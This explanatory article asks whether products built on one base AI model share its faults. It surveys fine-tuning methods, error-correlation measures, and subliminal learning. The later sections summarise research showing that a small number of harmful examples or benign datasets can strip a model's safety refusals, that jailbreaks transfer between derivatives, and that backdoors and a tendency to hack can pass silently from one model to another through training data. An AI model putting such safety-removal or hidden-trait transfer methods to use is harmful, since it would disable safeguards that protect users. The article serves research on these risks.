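# Do products built on one AI base model share its biases, backdoors and weaknesses?

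## How one base model becomes many products, and what correlated failure means

Many companies build AI products by taking a model that another organisation has released, adapting it to a task such as customer service, document processing or code generation, and selling the result under their own name. The released model is the *base model*, and anything built from it is a *derivative*. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave the name "foundation models" to models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They observed that almost every leading language system of the time already descended from a few such models. They saw this dependence as both a source of leverage and a single point of failure.

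Companies build on existing base models largely because training a new one is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI made an open family of models. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 high-end processors, and the later training that turned it into a reasoning model took about 9 days. A company that starts from the released base model doesn't need to repeat the 47 days of base training.

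A single base model can have many derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them. One family tree in their data starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own.

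Whether products built on the same base model fail independently matters to anyone who relies on more than one of them. A hospital that checks one assistant's answer against another's gains little if both get the same questions wrong. An attacker who finds a weakness in the base model may find the same weakness in every product built on it.

### How a base model comes about

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). *Pretraining* sets those numbers. The procedure runs through a huge corpus and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

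−Σ log p_θ(x_s | x_1, …, x_{s−1}),

a sum that shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to each token that actually comes next. For Olmo 3 this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to lengthen the texts it can handle.

After this stage, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia of the kind found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two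 terms and stops.

Those later stages change the weights again. *Instruction tuning* continues next-token training on questions paired with good answers, which teaches the format of an exchange. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of whole responses to the same question. The developer records which response people prefer and trains the model to make it more probable and the other less probable. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts people's ratings, while DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the pairs directly. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

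Models built on the same base sometimes share later training too. From one Olmo 3 base, the Allen Institute made a reasoning model (Think), a chat model (Instruct) and a set of research models trained by reinforcement learning alone (RL-Zero). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the family's energy use, reports that Think and Instruct branch only after a shared round of tuning on reasoning examples. They share this round because it improved the chat model's mathematics and code. A fault common to the two could therefore come from pretraining or from the shared round.

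### What product developers add

A downstream developer has six common tools for adapting a base model. A single product often combines several, such as a LoRA adapter trained on the company's own support tickets, compression to fit cheaper hardware, document search and a page of standing instructions.

| Method | What the developer does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset | Every weight can move |
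| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix product that the model adds to them | The original file stays as it was; the sum that the model computes with is different |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | New weights, without new training |
| Quantization (compression) | Stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16 | Weights shift by a rounding error |
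| Retrieval | Fetches documents at the time of a question and places them in the model's input | None |
| System prompt | Places standing instructions before the user's text | None |

Most generative models on Hugging Face now rely on LoRA adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. The adapted model computes with W + BA. BA has rank 16 at most, which limits the variety of changes it can make, but it has an entry for every entry of W, so it can shift all 16.8 million values at once. Training so few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that most of the model's behaviour stays the same.

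The simplest form of merging averages the weights of two models derived from the same base, θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where the developer chooses α. This can be done on an ordinary computer. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking, are merged models. A merged model has more than one parent, so a fault in it may have come from any of them.

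Compression usually changes the weights least. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly unpacks a 4-bit model, adds an adapter and compresses the result again, with a relative error of about 0.1–0.3% each time. Some 4-bit formats store a coarse code for each weight and a scale factor shared by a block of weights. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) adapts only the scale factors. Its four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each for a different task, have the same codes as the base in all 224 adapted layers. The more usual method, merging the adapter and compressing the model again, changed 7.4–8.0% of the code bytes. Since models adapted for different tasks can have identical codes, the proportion of stored numbers that models share is weak evidence of how similarly they behave.

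Retrieval and system prompts don't change the model's weights. Two products that differ only in their prompts and retrieved documents run the same function on different inputs, f_θ(prompt A, documents A, question) and f_θ(prompt B, documents B, question). Both contain everything stored in the weights, so any independence between them has to come from the inputs. Bommasani and colleagues counted prompting as a form of adaptation in 2021 because GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could take on a task from a plain-language description alone.

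### Two meanings of "pretrained"

Security papers often use "pretrained" for a released chat model that has already gone through instruction tuning and preference optimization. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether attacks carry over from pretrained to fine-tuned models, and it starts from an "aligned pretrained" model, one that already has safety training. This suits a study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, because a model without refusal training has no refusals to bypass. But a reader who takes "pretrained" literally will blame pretraining for a weakness that may have entered during safety training.

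Raw and chat-tuned bases also behave differently when tested. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of one model on the same questions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 for raw Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 for Meta's chat-tuned version. A result from one kind of base therefore needs to be tested on the other before anyone applies it there.

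### Persistence and correlation

A tester can find out whether a derivative keeps a trait of its base model by comparing the two. To find out whether several derivatives fail on the same inputs, the tester has to compare the derivatives with one another, input by input. People often confuse these two questions, but evidence on one does not settle the other.

A bias can persist across products without making them fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two models and two groups of two people. Each model misjudges one person from each group, so its error rate is 50% overall and within each group. If both models misjudge the same two people, neither model judges those two correctly. If the models misjudge different people, everyone is judged correctly by one of them. Every group statistic is the same in both cases,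 so an audit that reports only rates per group cannot distinguish them.

A trait can also change in every derivative and still change in the same way. Suppose a base model answers questions about medicine doses freely, and ten companies fine-tune it on the same popular safety dataset. All ten products might then refuse the same harmless question, a failure they share with each other but not with the base. Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern on Hugging Face, though in the models' labels (licence, language, task) rather than their behaviour. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent have more similar labels than a parent and its child do, because descendants change in a common direction, for instance from supporting many languages to supporting only English.

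Whether a second model helps depends on where the error came from. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors due to the training data from errors due to chance in the training run. If a dataset contains no member of a rare group, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person. If an unlucky run caused the error, retraining with a new random seed will often remove it. Their theorems concern classifiers that learn from a single dataset, so they apply to language models only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a gap in the base model's pretraining data would affect every derivative whose own data do not fill it, and repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed would do little to help.

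Research on correlated failure often goes by the name *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it as the state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". The term draws on farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole field of a single crop, but they show that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shared failure. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own imperfect judgement or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, with the same errors, instead of assessing the remaining applicants independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, the algorithm can be accurate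 enough that each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if they both used their own judgement.

The size of such losses is in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. It leaves other models of monoculture open. Models derived from one base do not quite fit the 2021 definition, because they are similar but not identical. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term in 2022 to cover systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, and Cohen and colleagues use the wider sense.

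### Measuring how often products fail together

Let F₁ equal 1 when one product fails on an input and 0 when it does not, and let F₂ do the same for another product. A failure can be a wrong answer, a biased decision or a successful attack. If both products fail on a share p of inputs, the *error correlation* ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation of F₁ and F₂:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

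Solving for the joint failure rate gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two products each fail on 5% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. If the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.7, both fail on 0.0025 + 0.7 × 0.0475, or about 3.6%. Once one product has failed on an input, the other then has about a 72% chance of failing on it, compared with 5% if failures were independent. This conditional probability matters to an attacker who starts with inputs that already break one product. The "transfer success rate" of Tan and colleagues is a joint failure rate, but they measure it on attack prompts instead of ordinary traffic, so it isn't directly comparable to an everyday error rate.

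Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic failure* for the case in which every system fails the same person. Their homogenization ratio divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independence would predict:

H = P(all k systems fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k).

An H of 1 is what independent failures would give, and 0 means that nobody fails everywhere. In the example, H is 3.6% divided by 0.25%, or about 14. H depends on the failure rate as well as on the coupling. For two systems with the same failure rate p, H equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so a ρ of 0.7 gives a ratio of 3.8 when the products fail 20% of the time and about 70 when they fail 1% of the time. Two papers that measure different failure rates can therefore report very different ratios for equally coupled models.

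Correlation is also limited, because it can understate how much failures overlap when the failure rates differ. If one product fails on 5% of inputs and another fails on 1%, all within that 5%, the better product never fails alone, yet ρ is only 0.44. H is 20, the highest value possible at those rates.

With more than two products, the failure rate and pairwise correlation are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Ten independent products with a 5% failure rate would all fail on about one input in ten trillion. If a common cause instead makes all ten succeed or fail together on 70% of inputs, and they fail independently on the rest, every pair has a correlation of 0.7. With the same 5% failure rate on both groups of inputs, all ten fail together on 3.5% of inputs, only slightly less often than two products would. If inputs instead vary smoothly in difficulty, following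 a beta distribution with the same failure rate and correlation, the figure is about 1.8%, so in both cases the eight extra products add little protection.

The *effective number of models* turns correlation into a head count. The average of N error indicators, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between every pair, has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent models would reach the same variance with a group of only

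N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten models at ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models (10/7.3), and ten at ρ = 0.4 to about 2.2 (10/4.6). Adding more models barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 at ρ = 0.7 and 2.5 at ρ = 0.4. The formula suits votes and averages. The joint failure rate is a better guide for a safety check in which one sound product is enough to catch the error.

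Both values of ρ come from Begin and colleagues, who measured about 0.70 between copies of one chat-tuned model and about 0.40 between models from different families. Derivatives of one base model fall into neither group, so the example shows only the harm such correlations would do if derivatives had them.

### Three views of the shared base

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all models adapted from a base inherit its defects. Another view is that adaptation overwrites enough of the base for the adapted models to fail separately. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022 lend this some support, because full fine-tuning produced less homogeneous outcomes than a small classifier on top of a frozen base. Others argue that models resemble one another for reasons beyond a shared base, such as common training data or similar preference optimization, so a company that switches to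 a different base may still have many of the same failures.

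## The view that the base persists

The view that the base persists starts from the 2021 warning by Bommasani and colleagues that adapted models inherit their base model's defects. They reasoned partly that a base model's abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them. Nobody can therefore list the model's flaws in advance, and a developer can't deliberately train away a flaw that nobody has found. In one passage they write that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw, but in another they write only that AI systems "might inherit" the biases of a few base models.

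Later work has supplied the mechanism that the warning lacked, along with experiments on what fine-tuning does inside a model. If the mechanism holds, it should apply to learned biases, planted backdoors and weakness to jailbreaks.

### What one training step changes

Fine-tuning is a long series of small steps. Let f_θ(x) be one output of the model on input x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let ℓ_i be the loss on training example i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ) from the weights θ. If the step is small, the output on x changes by about

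f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x) ≈ −η Σ_i ∇f_θ(x) · ∇ℓ_i(θ).

The gradient ∇f_θ(x) measures how strongly each weight influences the output on x, and ∇ℓ_i(θ) does the same for the loss on example i. Their inner product is large when the same weights strongly influence both and the effects don't cancel. Otherwise it is close to zero, and a training step on example i barely changes the output on x.

If a model scores an input by adding up the weights of its features, a training step changes only the scores of inputs that share a feature with the training example. Suppose the example has features 1 and 2, its score is 1 too low, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate η is 0.1. The step raises weights 1 and 2 by 0.1 each. An input with only feature 3 keeps its old score. An input with features 2 and 3 gains 0.1, although the model wasn't trained on it.

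An insurer that fine-tunes a base model on claims letters mostly changes the weights that matter for claims letters. On questions about drug doses, the product should answer roughly as the base would, including the base's mistakes. If ten companies fine-tune the same base and none trains on drug doses, all ten products should make those mistakes on the same questions. The argument therefore implies that the base's mistakes persist and that the products' failures are correlated, but only on inputs far from all the companies' fine-tuning data.

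This argument breaks down in three situations. With large steps, the terms that the approximation drops begin to matter. The first dropped term grows with η², so doubling the step doubles the predicted change but quadruples the error. With long training, the gradients change as the weights move, and many tiny changes in one direction can add up to a large one. The most serious problem is shared features. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it to refuse one kind of request may alter whatever it uses to refuse other kinds. The formula still holds in that case, but the inner product is no longer small.

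### The size of a LoRA update

LoRA seems to strengthen the case for persistence because the developer trains few parameters. In the earlier rank-16 example, the adapter has only 0.8% as many parameters as the matrix it modifies. For a square matrix with d rows and an adapter of rank r, this share is 2r/d.

Yet even the smallest adapter, with rank 1, can change behaviour widely. It consists of two vectors, a and b, which together hold 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the matrix W. When the layer receives an internal state h, it now computes Wh + b(a · h), so every input whose internal state points along a has its output shifted in the direction b. If a marked requests that the base refuses, and b led towards compliance, this one change could reverse the answers to thousands of different prompts. Developers also multiply the update by a scale factor of their choice, which changes the size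 of the update without changing the number of trained values.

Experiments support this view. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and then asked it for its favourite animal. A rank-8 adapter raised the share of answers containing "wolf" from 8.9% to 97.9%. A rank-256 adapter, with 32 times as many trained numbers, reached only 17.9% in the same setting. In adapters below rank 64, the strongest direction of the update alone reproduced most of the effect for the animals they tested.

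The same experiment also partly supports the first-order argument. The 97.9% figure applies when the system prompt at test time matches the one used in training. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt, the rank-8 adapter produced "wolf" in only 13.0% of answers. The adapter changed the model's behaviour drastically on inputs that resembled its training data and only slightly elsewhere.

### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

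Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to look inside fine-tuned models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models whose training they controlled completely. In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, and that letter was nearly always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, on strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these strings right by still counting *a* and adding one.

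Jain and colleagues found something close to this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A simple linear classifier could usually still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers. They call the added part a *wrapper*, a small transformation on top of an otherwise intact ability.

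They also trained the fine-tuned models to count a again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b, this took 100 to 1,000 steps if the pretraining data had included plenty of b's. If b had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps, a modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had been pretrained to count b.

A second test used models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one fine-tuning method, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81% against the fine-tuned model's 75%. The early gap suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability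 without deleting it.

These are small models on artificial tasks, and the result depends on gentle training. At the higher of two learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate, the classifier recovered less of the old count when b had been rare in pretraining. A wrapper also changes what users see, since the story model did write fewer twists. A hidden ability that survives may not matter for a product's everyday failures, but it does matter when something removes the wrapper, such as an attack or a customer's own fine-tuning.

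### Reversion towards pretraining

Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so it may be a wrapper too. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that later fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining, which they call *elasticity*. They tested two predictions of this claim.

The first was *resistance*, the idea that undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saved three successive versions of each, and collected responses from every version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses, and later versions on earlier versions' responses. Training later versions on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from large (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Part of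 the difference may be due to the texts, because the two directions use different sets and one may be easier to predict.

The other prediction, *rebound*, is that a model with more safety training loses it faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest and ended up least safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

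Their theoretical explanation treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. Under their assumptions, adding a small third dataset worsens the model's fit to the safety data faster than its fit to the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to how much larger the pretraining set is. With a thousand times as much pretraining data, safety would erode roughly a thousand times as fast. The theorem treats the three datasets as one pool and ignores their order, but real fine-tuning comes last, which may give it more influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as its main limitation.

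The rebound experiment does not clearly distinguish reversion from new learning either. Training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe whatever its pretraining. Reversion predicts the levelling-off, but a model that had simply learned the unsafe style would level off too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) offers a more specific account of the cause. In that study, the examples that do most to trigger reversion have large gradients, where the safety-trained model's predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets. These examples also produce the largest steps in the first-order formula.

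If elasticity is real, the pretrained behaviour would persist in a product built on a chat model, while the refusals added before release would be the first thing lost. Products that different companies fine-tune from the same chat model on harmless business data could then all lose some of the same safeguards, and would share a weakness that the released model did not show.

### Identifying the base from a derivative

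Derivatives keep enough of their base that it is often possible to work out which base a product came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test that needs only the models' outputs. It uses statistical hypothesis tests to check whether a suspect model's outputs are more similar to a possible parent's than those of unrelated models are. On more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

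The exact wording of an answer can change with a new system prompt or a round of fine-tuning, so later tests use signals that adaptation disturbs less. *Stemma* (2026) maps answers onto a small set of possible decisions and checks whether two models divide up the inputs in the same way. Derivatives often keep the fine detail of the base's decision boundaries, while independently trained models are less likely to reproduce it. The paper reports separating derivatives from independent models better than earlier methods did, across several model families and types of adaptation. A shared boundary is closer to shared failure than similar wording is, because both models make the same decision on inputs near it, right or wrong.

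A tester who has the weights can compare them directly or look for a watermark the developer planted. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that existing fingerprint methods rely on rules of thumb without statistical guarantees, which limits how far testers should trust them when models have complicated lineages.

Lineage tests show that adaptation usually leaves a detectable trace of the base, but they don't measure how much of a product's behaviour that trace accounts for. Test designers choose the signals that best survive adaptation, and a faint but consistent resemblance is enough to identify the base. A test could therefore match a product to its base even if the two had few failures in common.

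### Subliminal learning

Some evidence that a shared base matters comes from models trained on another model's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the central experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that professed love for a particular animal or person, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these lists. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

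When the prompt concerned Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The preferences were hard to detect in the teacher's number lists. For the panda, a classifier scored 0.53 at separating these lists from ordinary ones, where 0.50 is guessing. But the effect was weaker in Gemma students and almost absent in Ministral students. For some animals, including the elephant, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the control did.

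**Why a shared start helps.** Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which teacher and student start from identical weights θ₀ and each takes one small step. It uses the same first-order reasoning as before. Let the teacher's training on the trait move its weights by Δ_T. On any input, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student trains to close that gap. With a squared-error loss, its step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, and so

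Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's. Since the teacher moved in the direction that strengthens the trait, the student moves at least slightly the same way, or not at all. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives differ, and the gap in outputs includes every other difference between the two models, so the student's step can point either toward the teacher's or away from it.

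The argument covers a single training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether it holds over about 300 steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. It still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's training gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for recognising digits, with a mean cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that aligned with the digit gradient, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

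This result is a problem for the view that the base persists, because it shows that the first-order argument can fail as small changes accumulate over training steps. The training inputs were pure noise and the overlap at each step was tiny, yet behaviour on digits changed substantially. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour even on inputs that look unlike the fine-tuning data.

A shared starting point doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared quantum models with ordinary networks. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. In a narrow ordinary network, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, with wide variation between runs. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, it picked up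 almost nothing, because the teacher's change left hardly any trace in its digit outputs. In a separate test where the student also copied outputs on noise, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the common starting point. This is expected, since the theorem that predicts transfer is about small training steps.

Early results suggested that a student model must share its teacher's base to pick up the teacher's preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and found no transfer. After training, the share of answers naming cats fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, dogs from 10.1% to 5.2%, and tigers from 8.4% to 2.6%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher works something like a random scrambler, turning a preference into a slight shift in the numbers. It argues that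 only a student with the same internal structure can learn the same preference from that shift.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the requirement isn't absolute. They used small raw pretrained models and varied what teacher and student had in common. Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between different architectures. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in percentage points among those students. The Pythia models all trained on one corpus, in the same or a different order, while the OLMo models trained on the same or different corpora.

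| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data or order only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Much less transfers between two models that began pretraining from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order than between two copies of one finished model. Derivatives of a single base belong in the first row, where conditions are most favourable for transfer.

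The advantage of a shared base is less clear when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a common way of training smaller models. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a shared base in their small Pythia models, and in a wider test, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer may not be subliminal in the original sense, because the probabilities cover every word, including the names of animals. When the researchers removed those names from a version of the training that used only the most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

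Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their Qwen experiments, the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappeared under full fine-tuning, and usually faded when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues obtained it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with 160 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the Qwen model. So LoRA isn't strictly necessary, but it remains unsettled whether full fine-tuning produces the effect in large chat models. The dependence on the prompt matters more for products. A company that trains on another product's output and then writes its own system prompt might never see the trait, even if the weights contain it.

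Recent papers report that traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor, better letter-counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment, though all of these results were sensitive to the exact set-up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits often increase in the student along with the teacher's own trait, so a test for one trait can miss part of what was transferred. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student in a chain fades only slowly as each student teaches the next.

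Subliminal learning supports the idea that copies of one base model respond to the same small changes in similar ways. It does not show that the base's own faults survive fine-tuning, because in these experiments the trait is added after the base is finished. But it does give faults a second way to spread between products. If one company's model acquires a bias and another company trains on its output, the bias is more likely to pass when both products started from the same base, even if the second company has filtered out every visible sign of it.

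## The view that adaptation overwrites the base

The opposing view is that adaptation changes a base model so much that the products built on it fail on different inputs. Developers fine-tune a model to change how it handles the material in their data, but the training often damages other behaviour. Since developers train on different data, both the intended and unintended changes should vary between products.

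Developers adapt the same base model in very different ways. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. A reviewed sample included models for programming, cybersecurity and screening harmful content. Developers had used ordinary fine-tuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights, and some had deliberately removed the model's refusals. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so it shows the range of adaptations but not how common each one is.

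### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns a new task can lose much of its skill at an old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because fine-tuning minimises the loss only on the new data, so nothing in the procedure prevents a change that improves the new answers from spoiling old ones.

Suppose again that a model adds up the weights of an input's features, and that three features each have a weight of 0.5. An old input with features 1 and 2 should score 1, and it does. The developer now trains the model on a new input with features 2 and 3, which should score 2. Gradient descent raises weights 2 and 3 to 1.0 each, so the new input is now right, but the old one scores 1.5. Weights of 0, 1 and 1 would have fit both inputs exactly, so the model lost the old answer only because the developer left the old example out of the new training.

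An input with only feature 1 would have kept its score, as expected from the first-order argument for persistence. The two views therefore differ on how much of a language model's behaviour depends on the weights that training on a typical company's data would change. Most of the base model's behaviour survives if that overlap is small, but if it is large, training on a few thousand customer emails could disturb behaviour unrelated to customer service.

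### The experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share a base fail the same people more often. They expected models that shared more of the base to have a higher homogenization ratio, which is the rate at which the models fail together divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent.

For images they used CLIP, a vision model from OpenAI, and a collection of celebrity photographs. One task was to detect earrings and the other to detect a necklace. They built models for each task in three ways:

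- **Training from scratch:** a network with CLIP's architecture but random starting weights learned only from the celebrity photographs.
- **Linear probing:** CLIP's weights stayed frozen, and only a simple classifier on top of its output was trained.
- **Full fine-tuning:** every weight in CLIP could change.

They repeated each procedure with five random seeds and checked how often both models got the same photograph wrong. They also tried eyeglasses and neckties, but dropped those tasks because they were so easy that no photograph was misclassified by all four models.

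For language, the researchers used RoBERTa-base, a model from 2019, and four text classification tasks: film reviews, news articles, Yahoo texts and hate speech. They compared linear probing, full fine-tuning and BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer. No text appeared in all four tasks, so they couldn't check for joint failures on individual texts. Instead, they calculated the ratio for groups of texts, sorted by whether they contained male or female words.

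In the image tests, the models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, followed by the probes and then the fully fine-tuned models. In the language tests, probing again led to more homogeneous failures than full fine-tuning, while BitFit and full fine-tuning were about equal.

The researchers had predicted the opposite result for training from scratch. They suggest that models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protected the other models from those quirks. If so, sharing a small dataset can make two models fail more alike than sharing a large base does.

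The difference between probing and full fine-tuning is easier to explain. A probe calculates w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the frozen base's description of input x and w is the part the developer trains. If CLIP's description of a dark photograph contains almost no information about jewellery, no choice of w can recover the missing information, so the earring and necklace probes are both unreliable on that photograph. Full fine-tuning changes φ separately for each task, so each model can correct some of the base's blind spots and introduce new ones.

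As with compressed models, the share of unchanged weights predicted behaviour poorly. BitFit left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and full fine-tuning left none, yet the two methods produced models whose failures were about equally homogeneous.

These experiments show that sharing a base doesn't always make failures more alike, but they are weaker evidence about today's products. The CLIP model had 150 million parameters, and all the models chose from fixed labels instead of writing answers. The models in each comparison did different tasks, whereas rival products often do the same one. But the two image tasks used the same photographs, so products adapted on separate data might diverge more.

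### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In a more recent test, on chat models, Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning often weakens a base model's trained refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* recounts their finding that about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. They also found that popular harmless datasets weakened it, including Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning can therefore affect behaviour that isn't close to its training data, so a company's business data could weaken refusals even though they usually contain no harmful requests.

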